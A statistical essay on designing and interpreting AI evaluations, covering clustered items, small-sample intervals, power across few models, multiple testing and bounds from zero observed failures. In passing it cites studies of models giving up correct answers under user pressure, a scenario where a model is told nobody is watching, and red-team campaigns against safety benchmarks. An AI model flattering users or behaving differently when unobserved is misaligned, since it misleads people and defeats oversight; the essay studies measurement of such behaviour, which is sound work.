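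In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tests whether the design effect can be predicted before an evaluation. One benchmark he used, GSM-Symbolic, turns school mathematics questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty and measured how much a small mathematics model's score varied between sets. He also checked how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

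| Composition of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the pool's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in every row, so nothing in an ordinary analysis would have warned the evaluator. The formula did predict the problem. Using 15 other questions, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.66 for ten templates with ten variants. The ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points, multiplied by √7.66, is 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 he measured. (The spread in the top row is below 3.4 because 100 templates used up a large part of the pool.)

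Tasks in the same cluster are sometimes less correlated than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

These figures are for one system's score. In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between score *differences*. If a template is easy for both models, its easiness cancels out, and the design effect may be much smaller. But if a template suits one model better than the other, its variants repeat that advantage, and the evaluator should still treat them as a cluster.

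The usual corrections estimate the variation between clusters from the evaluation's own data, so they need a fair number of clusters. Qiu tested a common method that resamples whole repositories. With two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. When Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval using a ρ from earlier results, it contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated designs. It's even easier to avoid the problem by writing more templates and fewer variants of each.

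### Small evaluations

The formulas above assume that the average of many scores is approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this assumption for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true success rates. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often in smaller evaluations.

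One cause is that the method estimates the standard error from the same few scores. If an agent fails none of its tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. If it fails 1 task in 20, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates and stops too early at the upper end:

| Method | 95% interval for 1 failure in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% |
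| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% |

For a safety claim, the upper end of the interval matters most. Of the four intervals, only the normal one appears to exclude a failure rate of 20%.

The Wilson interval contains every rate that a test would not reject, where the test computes the standard error from the rate being tested rather than the observed rate. The exact interval does the same with binomial probabilities, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which every rate is equally plausible and updates it on the data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single system, and a Bayesian model for paired comparisons. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because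 the true rates come from the uniform distribution that those methods assume. But in simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation.

An exact test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes uses only the items where the systems differ, and compares how those items split between the systems with what coin flips would produce. If five items differ, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result will be null even if all five items favour the same system.

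### Hierarchical models

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework designed for small and clustered evaluations, which treats the data as a hierarchy. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of correct answers on each benchmark is binomial, and the log-odds of a correct answer vary around an average for the domain (coding or reasoning). The domain averages vary around an average for the model, and the model averages vary around an overall average. The software estimates all levels together and reports a range of plausible values for each. The estimate for a benchmark with few items also uses data from the other benchmarks, which moves it towards their estimates. This is called *partial pooling*.

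With 257 to 3,498 items per benchmark, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests gave much the same differences. The advantages of HiBayES should be greater when data are scarce or unusually variable. On the GAIA results, its model fitted better when it allowed success rates to vary more than a binomial model does. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also find more variability than binomial sampling predicts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. They conclude that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty in comparisons between agents.

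*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models gave estimates of the effect of reasoning effort that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling clusters. This stability is useful, but it comes partly from the prior, so anyone claiming a null result needs to check how much the prior influenced it. In the comparison of GPT-4o with Claude, the prior for the overall difference between models has a standard deviation of about 0.14 in log-odds, or 3.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. Data from thousands of items can outweigh this prior, but with 20 tasks per model, the estimated difference would be small largely because the prior favors small differences.

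In an extreme case from the GAIA analysis, Luettgau and colleagues report that the effects of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 were "not different from 0", but they had tested each model at only one level of effort, so their data contain no information about the effect of changing it.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unsafe. It requires the narrower of the two 95% intervals to lie entirely inside the wider one, and sets no margin for an acceptable difference. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 items right (an interval of about 78% to 82%) and model B gets 14 of 20 right (about 48% to 85%). They count as equivalent under this rule, although B could be 30 points worse. Testing B on more items would narrow its interval and make the rule harder to satisfy. It would be better to use the same statistical model to compute the range of plausible differences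 between A and B, then check whether that range fits inside a margin chosen in advance.

No method of analysis makes a very small comparison sensitive. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, whereas *evalstats* reports no statistics below 15. With 15 questions, one answer to each, and Miller's variances, the minimum detectable effect is close to 50 points. A good small-sample interval will show how little the evaluation has ruled out.

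### Power calculated after the result

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that calculating *observed power* after a null result adds nothing to the p-value. Researchers sometimes do this calculation by putting the observed difference into the power formula as if it were the true one, and they take a high result as a sign that the null result is convincing. However, observed power depends only on the p-value and the significance level. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 25%, and a p-value of 1 gives 5%.

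The monitoring example has an observed power of 5% because its observed difference is zero. If the developer had run 200,000 scenarios per condition and again found equal rates of 6%, the observed power would still be 5%, even though the 95% interval would have narrowed to about ±0.15 percentage points.

Observed power can even rank null results in the wrong order. Suppose two evaluations each have a standard error of 2 points, and one finds a rise of 3 points while the other finds a rise of 0.2. Their observed powers are 32% and 5%. If higher observed power made a null result stronger evidence of no effect, the 3-point rise would be better evidence of no effect than the 0.2-point rise.

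Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating a minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect after the data are collected. In one of their examples, a test with about 97% power to detect an effect of 4 gave a non-significant result. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data did not rule out an effect of 4.

Some critics think people apply this argument too broadly. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is seldom informative for a single test, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey's paper against every power calculation that uses observed effects. A later post on the same blog, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), adds that doing a power analysis after collecting the data does not in itself make it invalid. Its validity depends on where the effect size comes from. An evaluator can calculate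 the power for a four-point rise before or after the experiment, provided they chose four points based on the decision at hand and not on the results. In the monitoring example, the calculated chance of detection is then three in ten, whatever difference the developer observes.

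## Statistical power across many tests and few models

The calculations so far concern one model or a comparison of two, where more scenarios give a more precise answer. Many evaluations address a broader question, such as whether larger models deceive more, or whether models trained to reason at length are harder to talk out of a correct answer. For such questions, the *unit of analysis* (what counts as one independent observation) is the model, so each model adds one data point whether the evaluator sent it 200 prompts or 200,000.

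### A correlation across six models

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested how six models respond to a user who disagrees with them. Each model read 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, and judged whether each was truthful. In one condition, the user then contradicted the model's judgment. Jittham recorded the share of reviews each model called truthful before any pressure (its "truth-bias") and the share on which it gave up a correct answer under pressure. GPT-4.1 had a truth-bias of 92.5%, which left it little room to agree further, so Jittham tested whether models with a higher truth-bias generally capitulate less. The correlation across the six models was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

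The usual 95% interval for a correlation r across n independent models comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

The analyst computes z ± 1.96/√(n − 3) and converts both ends back to correlations with tanh. Here r is −0.155 before rounding, so z is −0.156 and its standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577. The interval for z runs from −1.288 to 0.975, which gives correlations from −0.86 to +0.75. Jittham reports a similar interval, −0.85 to +0.70. The data are compatible with anything from a very strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

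The formula contains the number of models but not the number of prompts. The study collected 4,800 judgments across its four conditions, but 4.8 million judgments with the same correlation would have given the same interval. More prompts would still help, because noisy measurement weakens correlations and more prompts would measure each model's two rates more accurately.

The published figures also show how much depends on individual models. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation is +0.54. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is −0.70.

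Setting atanh(r) equal to 2.80 standard errors gives the number of models needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

n = 3 + 7.85/atanh(r)².

For r = 0.5 this is about 29 models. Six models have about a 16% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

| Models | 95% interval if the observed correlation is zero | Smallest true correlation detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | ±0.81 | 0.92 |
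| 10 | ±0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | ±0.44 | 0.59 |
| 29 | ±0.37 | 0.50 |
| 79 | ±0.22 | 0.31 |

Jittham's appendix on power correctly calls the result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect". Another appendix, however, uses the same coefficient to claim that baseline credulity doesn't straightforwardly predict capitulation. With six models, only the first reading is defensible. The study recommends that future work test at least 15 to 20 models, but that would give only 48% to 62% power to detect a correlation of 0.5.

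Rank correlations, which many AI papers prefer because they are less sensitive to outliers, need slightly more models than ordinary correlations to reach the same power. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how well image classifiers perform on unfamiliar data, simulated a rank correlation across 27 models and found about 68% power when the true correlation was 0.5. Fisher's formula gives 77% for an ordinary correlation.

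Six models can be enough for other claims. In Jittham's study, pressure raised every model's truth-bias, by between 4 and 15 points. The average rise is 11.2 points in the published table (12.8 in the text). If we treat the six rises as observations, the 95% interval for the average is about 7 to 15 points. This works because each model serves as its own control and the effect is large compared with its variation between models.

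The comparison of reasoning with non-reasoning models is much weaker. Non-reasoning models gave up correct answers in 21.5% of trials and reasoning models in 17.3%. Treating the 600 trials per class as independent observations would give a 95% interval of about 0 to 9 points for the gap. But the study has only three pairs of models, each from a different developer, and the gaps within those pairs were −5, +9.5 and +8 points. Treating each pair as one observation widens the interval to −16 to +24 points. The wider interval is the relevant one for a claim about reasoning models in general, because the narrower one describes only these particular models.

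### Models that are related to each other

Fisher's formula assumes that models are independent, but they usually aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to that rate, as did sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers.

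*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Averaging three forecasts with errors this correlated gives about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts. The study measures agreement on individual questions, so its figure can't be used directly in a calculation about correlations across models. Still, the result makes it hard to justify treating each model as an independent sample.

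Biologists have the same difficulty when they correlate traits across species that share ancestors. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) notes that n related species carry less information than n independent ones, and in extreme cases no more than a single species. For AI models, a common approximation divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where m is the number of models per family and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two variables' within-family correlations. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 models from five families of six, and both within-family correlations are 0.7. The divisor is 3.45, so the 30 models carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The smallest detectable correlation rises from 0.49 to about 0.82.

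*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) treats model family as a possible confounder and reports correlations within each family. It also reports the correlation after controlling for model size. These checks are worth copying, although each within-family correlation uses even fewer models than the overall one.

### What a battery does to power

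Evaluators also lose power when they correct for running many tests. If a new model version is unchanged on 20 behaviours and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. An estimate then has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. At the original threshold, a test has 80% power if the true effect is 2.80 standard errors from zero. That effect is below the new threshold, so the test's power falls to 41%. The evaluator needs 90% more items to get back to 80%.

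The sample size needed to correct for multiple tests grows slowly with the number of tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard multiplies the required sample by 2.11. Among pairs whose scores differed by 2 to 5 points, the correction raised the proportion without enough data from 4 in 10 to 6 in 10.

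Even without a correction, a battery of tests rarely detects every real change. If ten behaviours have really changed and each independent test has 80% power, the evaluator finds all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and misses two on average. A report that labels behaviours "changed" or "unchanged" by significance will therefore usually label some real changes "unchanged". Raising the chance of finding all ten to 80% takes about twice as much data.

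Corrections of this kind protect against false alarms, but in safety work a missed harm is often the worse mistake. A developer who hopes to report "no significant increase in any of 20 harms" benefits from a stricter correction. To claim that all 20 changes are smaller than a margin, the evaluator should run 20 equivalence tests and require every one to pass. This needs no correction, because a harm beyond the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. However, requiring every test to pass also reduces power. If the 20 tests are independent and each has 80% power, a model with no changes would pass all of them about 1% of the time.

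*False-discovery control* is a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false findings among those the evaluator reports, rather than the chance of any false finding. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The first k results count as findings. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied this procedure to 166 tests, and 77 counted as findings, with a cutoff near p = 0.023. Bonferroni would have set the cutoff at 0.0003. A one-sided test that had 80% power before correction would have about 69% power at the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff and 17% at the Bonferroni cutoff.

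The advantage disappears when few effects are strong. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports 20 tests of whether the format of a written theory affects the code a model produces from it. Three p-values were below 0.05 (0.001, 0.028 and 0.035). Only the smallest survives the Bonferroni correction, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would give the same result.

An evaluator with one main question can often avoid the problem by specifying a single pooled test in advance. In Jittham's study, the pooled test had over 99% power to detect the effect of pressure, while the tests of individual models had between 42% and 80%. Five of the six individual tests were significant, but only two would remain so after a Bonferroni correction. Jittham gives the pooled test as a reason for not correcting the individual tests. This seems reasonable as long as readers treat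 the individual results as exploratory. A pooled test works best when the effects have the same sign, because opposite effects offset each other in the average.

To compare several models, an evaluator can instead start with an *omnibus test* for any difference among them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on the same 1,497 questions. The omnibus test found clear differences (p = 0.0005). Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. The nonsignificant results for the other 12 pairs are weak evidence that those models perform equally, because the corrected tests had limited power. Given the published standard error of about 1.3 points, the smallest difference they would detect with 80% power is about 4.8 points, and only the gap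 between the best and worst models was larger than that.

### When weak null results add up

A battery of tests can also be more informative than any single test in it. Suppose 12 independent evaluations each have only 30% power to detect an effect, and none is significant at the 5% level. If the effect is present in all of them, the chance of 12 null results is 0.7¹², or 1.4%. If there is no effect, the chance is 0.95¹², or 54%. Twelve null results are therefore 39 times as probable without the effect as with it, while a single null result is only 1.4 times as probable.

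This calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Twelve tests of the same model often share prompts, a grader, or a baseline run, so an unlucky draw in one tends to recur in the others. Mandujano Reyes found a milder version of this effect in a simulation of four equally good models. Because the six pairwise tests had models in common, they produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. The table shows how correlated errors affect the 12 weak tests.

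| Correlation between the tests' errors | All 12 null if the effect is real | All 12 null if there is no effect | Likelihood ratio for no effect | Power of one pooled test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.4% | 54% | 39 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 68% | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 1.4 | 30% |

With a correlation of 0.5, twelve null results are weaker evidence against an effect than one null result from a test with 80% power. The last column also shows why averaging the estimates is better than counting how many are significant, as it was in the trials of clot-dissolving drugs.

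Weak null results add up to stronger evidence only if every test is for the same effect. If the model has become worse on only one of the 12 behaviours, the other 11 tests provide no evidence about it, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1.4 no matter how many tests of other behaviours the evaluator adds.

### Partial pooling across tests

Partial pooling is a compromise between pooling all tests, which hides differences between them, and analysing each test separately, which leaves out information from the others. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) recommends it, and HiBayES also uses it. The paper's example is a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants that ran at eight sites. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at five with Bonferroni and at six with false-discovery control. These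 corrections raise the evidence needed to declare an effect but leave each site's estimate unchanged, whereas partial pooling adjusts the estimates.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula for the simplest case. If the true effects have mean μ and variance τ², and one test gives an estimate Z with sampling variance σ², the pooled estimate is

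μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (Z − μ), with variance τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

Say that a new model version misbehaves more often across a battery, by 2 points on average, and the true increases vary between tests with a standard deviation of 1 point. One test, with a standard error of 2 points, shows no increase at all. By itself, its 95% interval is ±3.9 points around zero. The formula gives it a weight of 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 1.6 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 3.4. The best guess for this behaviour is that it got worse like the others and the test missed it. (This treats μ and τ as known. In a small battery they are themselves uncertain, and the interval should be wider.)

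Luettgau and colleagues say that analysts who use such a model need no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the effects together. Gelman and colleagues agree, and add that false positives are the wrong concern when true effects are almost never exactly zero. But partial pooling relies on the tests being similar enough that each result is evidence about the others. If the same battery includes one test of help with weapons, and it shows an 8-point increase, the formula reduces that estimate to 3.2 points. An evaluator should analyse such a test separately when there is reason to think the behaviour has different causes, or when missing a real increase would be especially harmful.

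### Why interactions need larger samples

Evaluators often want to know whether an effect depends on another factor. In the monitoring example, the notice that nobody is watching might have a larger effect in coding scenarios than in office scenarios. Statisticians call this difference between two effects an *interaction*, and the average effect across both kinds of scenario the *main effect*.

In a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates how much larger a sample an interaction needs than a main effect. Suppose N runs are split equally among the four combinations of notice and scenario type, and the outcome has the same standard deviation σ in each. The main effect compares two groups of N/2 runs, so its standard error is √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four averages of N/4 runs each, so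 its standard error is √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N. Because this standard error is twice as large, an interaction the same size as the main effect needs four times the sample for the same power, and an interaction half that size needs sixteen times the sample.

| Rise in coding scenarios | Rise in office scenarios | Main effect | Interaction | Runs needed for 80% power on the interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
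| 8 points | 0 points | 4 points | 8 points | 1,440 |
| 6 points | 2 points | 4 points | 4 points | 5,760 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 4 points | 2 points | 23,040 |

The unpaired design needs 1,440 runs to detect a four-point main effect. The last column scales that number up, and the results are slightly approximate because σ depends on the failure rate. With only 1,440 runs, the power to detect a two-point interaction is 10%. Gelman calculates that, under those conditions, statistically significant estimates are on average more than three times too large.

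The factors of four and sixteen depend on how the analyst defines the main effect. If the main effect is the effect in one baseline group, such as office scenarios alone, its standard error is larger, so the factors fall to two and eight. Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the main effect a reasonable default in psychology and medicine. I know of no reason to expect the same ratio in AI systems, so an evaluator should choose the size of interaction that matters, as with any other margin.

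People often claim an interaction without testing for one. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes the mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. If the notice has a significant effect in coding scenarios (p = 0.03) and a non-significant one in office scenarios (p = 0.12), the two effects could easily be equal. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) avoids this error in a study of multilingual models. Human ratings of equivalence correlated with one measure and not with another. Because low power could explain the second result, the paper tests the difference between the two correlations directly, and finds a gap of 0.41 with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68.

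### Planning a battery

When the claim is about models in general, adding models usually does more than adding items. Suppose the effect of the notice varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the budget allows 6,000 scenarios per condition in total. Six models with 1,000 scenarios each give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the average effect. Thirty models with 200 each give 0.7, assuming independent models and separate scenarios. With six models and unlimited scenarios, it would still be 1.2. It therefore makes sense to plan in this order:

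1. Decide whether the claim concerns particular models or models in general. For a general claim, choose the smallest correlation or average effect that would matter, calculate how many models it requires, and allow for shared families. If too few models exist, either limit the claim to the ones tested or vary the property within a model, for example by training versions that differ only in that property.
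2. Choose the tests, and name one pooled test as the primary one if a single question matters most. If several tests need their own verdicts, adjust the sample size for the correction. The multiplier of 7.85 becomes 11.7 for five tests and 14.9 for twenty. Include an interaction among them only if the budget covers it.
3. Choose the number of items so that each model's sampling error is small compared with the differences between models. Past that point, more items barely narrow the answer to a general question. For a claim about one model, items are the main limit.
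4. Add repeated answers last, and mainly where new items are expensive.

Repeats matter more if the evaluator wants a separate verdict for each model on each question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, calculates that five repeats per combination give only 15% to 19% power to detect even a large difference. Reaching 80% takes 15 to 25 repeats. Five repeats did reliably measure the average number of brands in each combination, so they may be enough for a pooled analysis.

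The number of tests also affects how many models the evaluator needs. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) examined 63 correlations across 79 models and simulated its power both with and without a correction for all 63. By Fisher's formula, a study of 79 models can detect a correlation of 0.31 or larger in a single test, but only 0.45 or larger after that correction. Detecting a correlation of 0.31 with the correction would take about 175 models, more than most evaluators could find, so testing fewer correlations would be more practical.

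## What zero observed failures show

When a single model never fails, the number of independent trials is enough to calculate the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

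If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this *rule of three* to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%.

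Zero failures in 520 prompts give an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper end, 0.71%, because half of the 5% error probability applies to its lower end. Evaluators who want a different confidence level can replace 0.05 in the formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* suggests for small medical studies. At 99% confidence, the one-sided bound is 0.88%.

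The 3/n formula assumes independent trials. The red team that paraphrased 20 requests 25 ways had the equivalent of about 38 independent prompts, so 500 refusals would rule out only failure rates above roughly 7.6%, not 0.6%. The formula also assumes a small sample from a large population. *Missing data as data* points out that reports of no burglary from 99% of a city's residents are much stronger evidence than the same reports from 10%. Likewise, an evaluator who can test nearly every item on a finite list, such as all the commands a tool accepts, can rule out much lower failure rates than 3/n suggests.

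The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose an old model failed twice in 2,000 trials, a rate of 0.1%, and its replacement has not failed in 520. A cautious developer who uses 0.57% as the new model's rate will keep the old model, although nothing suggests the new one is worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in further calculations. It recommends a prior distribution based on everything known about the event, because priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After 520 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that.

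### How often an unsafe model passes

The same expression, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate produces a clean result:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
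| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of observing zero failures below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur applies these requirements to eight public test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, and the eighth, XSTest, has 250. The largest has 2,100, so none is large enough to meet the 5% standard for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

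Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than putting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 23% power for that comparison, and HarmBench, with 400, has 19%. On either benchmark, though, a model with a 1% failure rate would be very unlikely to show zero failures.

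These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on failure rates that Kaur assumed. Two of the suites aren't designed to elicit harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean result on either would be weak evidence about harmful output at any sample size.

### Why rare failures leave clean results uninformative

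Kaur works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. She says the mathematics in her July 2026 preprint is elementary and claims novelty only for its consequences for evaluation design. Readers can check her derivations by hand, but the assumed failure rates need more scrutiny.

Suppose one hypothesis gives a failure rate of p and the other gives a lower rate, rp. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is

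Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

The difference between the numbers of failures expected under the two hypotheses is np(1 − r). With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers are 5.2 and 2.6, so seeing no failures strongly favours the lower rate. At rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the expected numbers are 0.052 and 0.026, so a clean result is very likely under both hypotheses and Λ is 0.97. As the behaviour gets rarer with n fixed, Λ approaches 1, the value at which a clean result favours neither hypothesis.

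The formula also gives the lowest rate at which a test of feasible size is informative. If the evaluator can run at most N trials and requires Λ to be no higher than τ, p must be at least about

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

The threshold τ depends on how bad a wrong release would be. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum, compares each failure rate with half that rate, and requires only that zero observed failures halve the odds of the higher rate. The lowest rate that meets this requirement is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. For rarer harms, she argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

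That limit depends on the number of prompts, taken here as 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used automated graders on a sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT responses after one release. With that many trials, the limit drops to about 2 in a million. Requiring stronger evidence raises the limit. If a clean result has to lower the odds by a factor of 100, the limit at 100,000 prompts is about 9 in 100,000.

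An evaluator can also broaden what counts as a failure. If a grader flags partial or borderline harmful answers as well as complete ones, failures become more common, and the evaluator can learn more about them from the same number of prompts. The claim is then about those milder failures, and applying it to serious ones requires evidence of how the two are related.

### One failure compared with none

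If one failure rate is twice the other, each observed failure roughly doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate. The table applies this to 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
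| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence when the failure rate is ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)], which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, a clean result moves the odds more than one failure does. She uses this to argue against critics who dismiss clean results altogether.

The comparison is less favourable to clean results than it sounds. If the higher rate is about 0.27%, twice 0.133%, a single failure favours neither rate. Above 0.27%, a single failure supports the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts more failures than that. In the first two rows of the table, "stronger evidence" therefore means only that zero failures are more reassuring than one, which is obvious. A clean result outweighs a single failure that supports the higher rate only if that rate is between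 0.133% and 0.27%.

A failure can also show that a model is capable of the behavior being tested, which no number of refusals can rule out. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon and can reproduce the output, the model is capable of producing them. Kaur warns against confusing whether a model can fail with how often it does, because this can make one failure look many times more informative about the failure rate than it is.

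### Red-team campaigns

When testers use a procedure other than a fixed list of prompts, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with two detection rates. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. After n independent clean results, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no failures is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe, so it favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. Two independent campaigns with no failures favour it by 81 to 1. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by 9 to 1.

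Now suppose another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. A campaign by this team has a 10% chance of finding nothing if the system is unsafe and a 15% chance if it is acceptable, so a clean campaign favours "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1. Five clean campaigns favour it by about 7.6 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the first team. Both teams have the same 90% success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate doesn't determine how strongly a clean campaign favours "acceptable". These numbers are invented, as Kaur says of her own.

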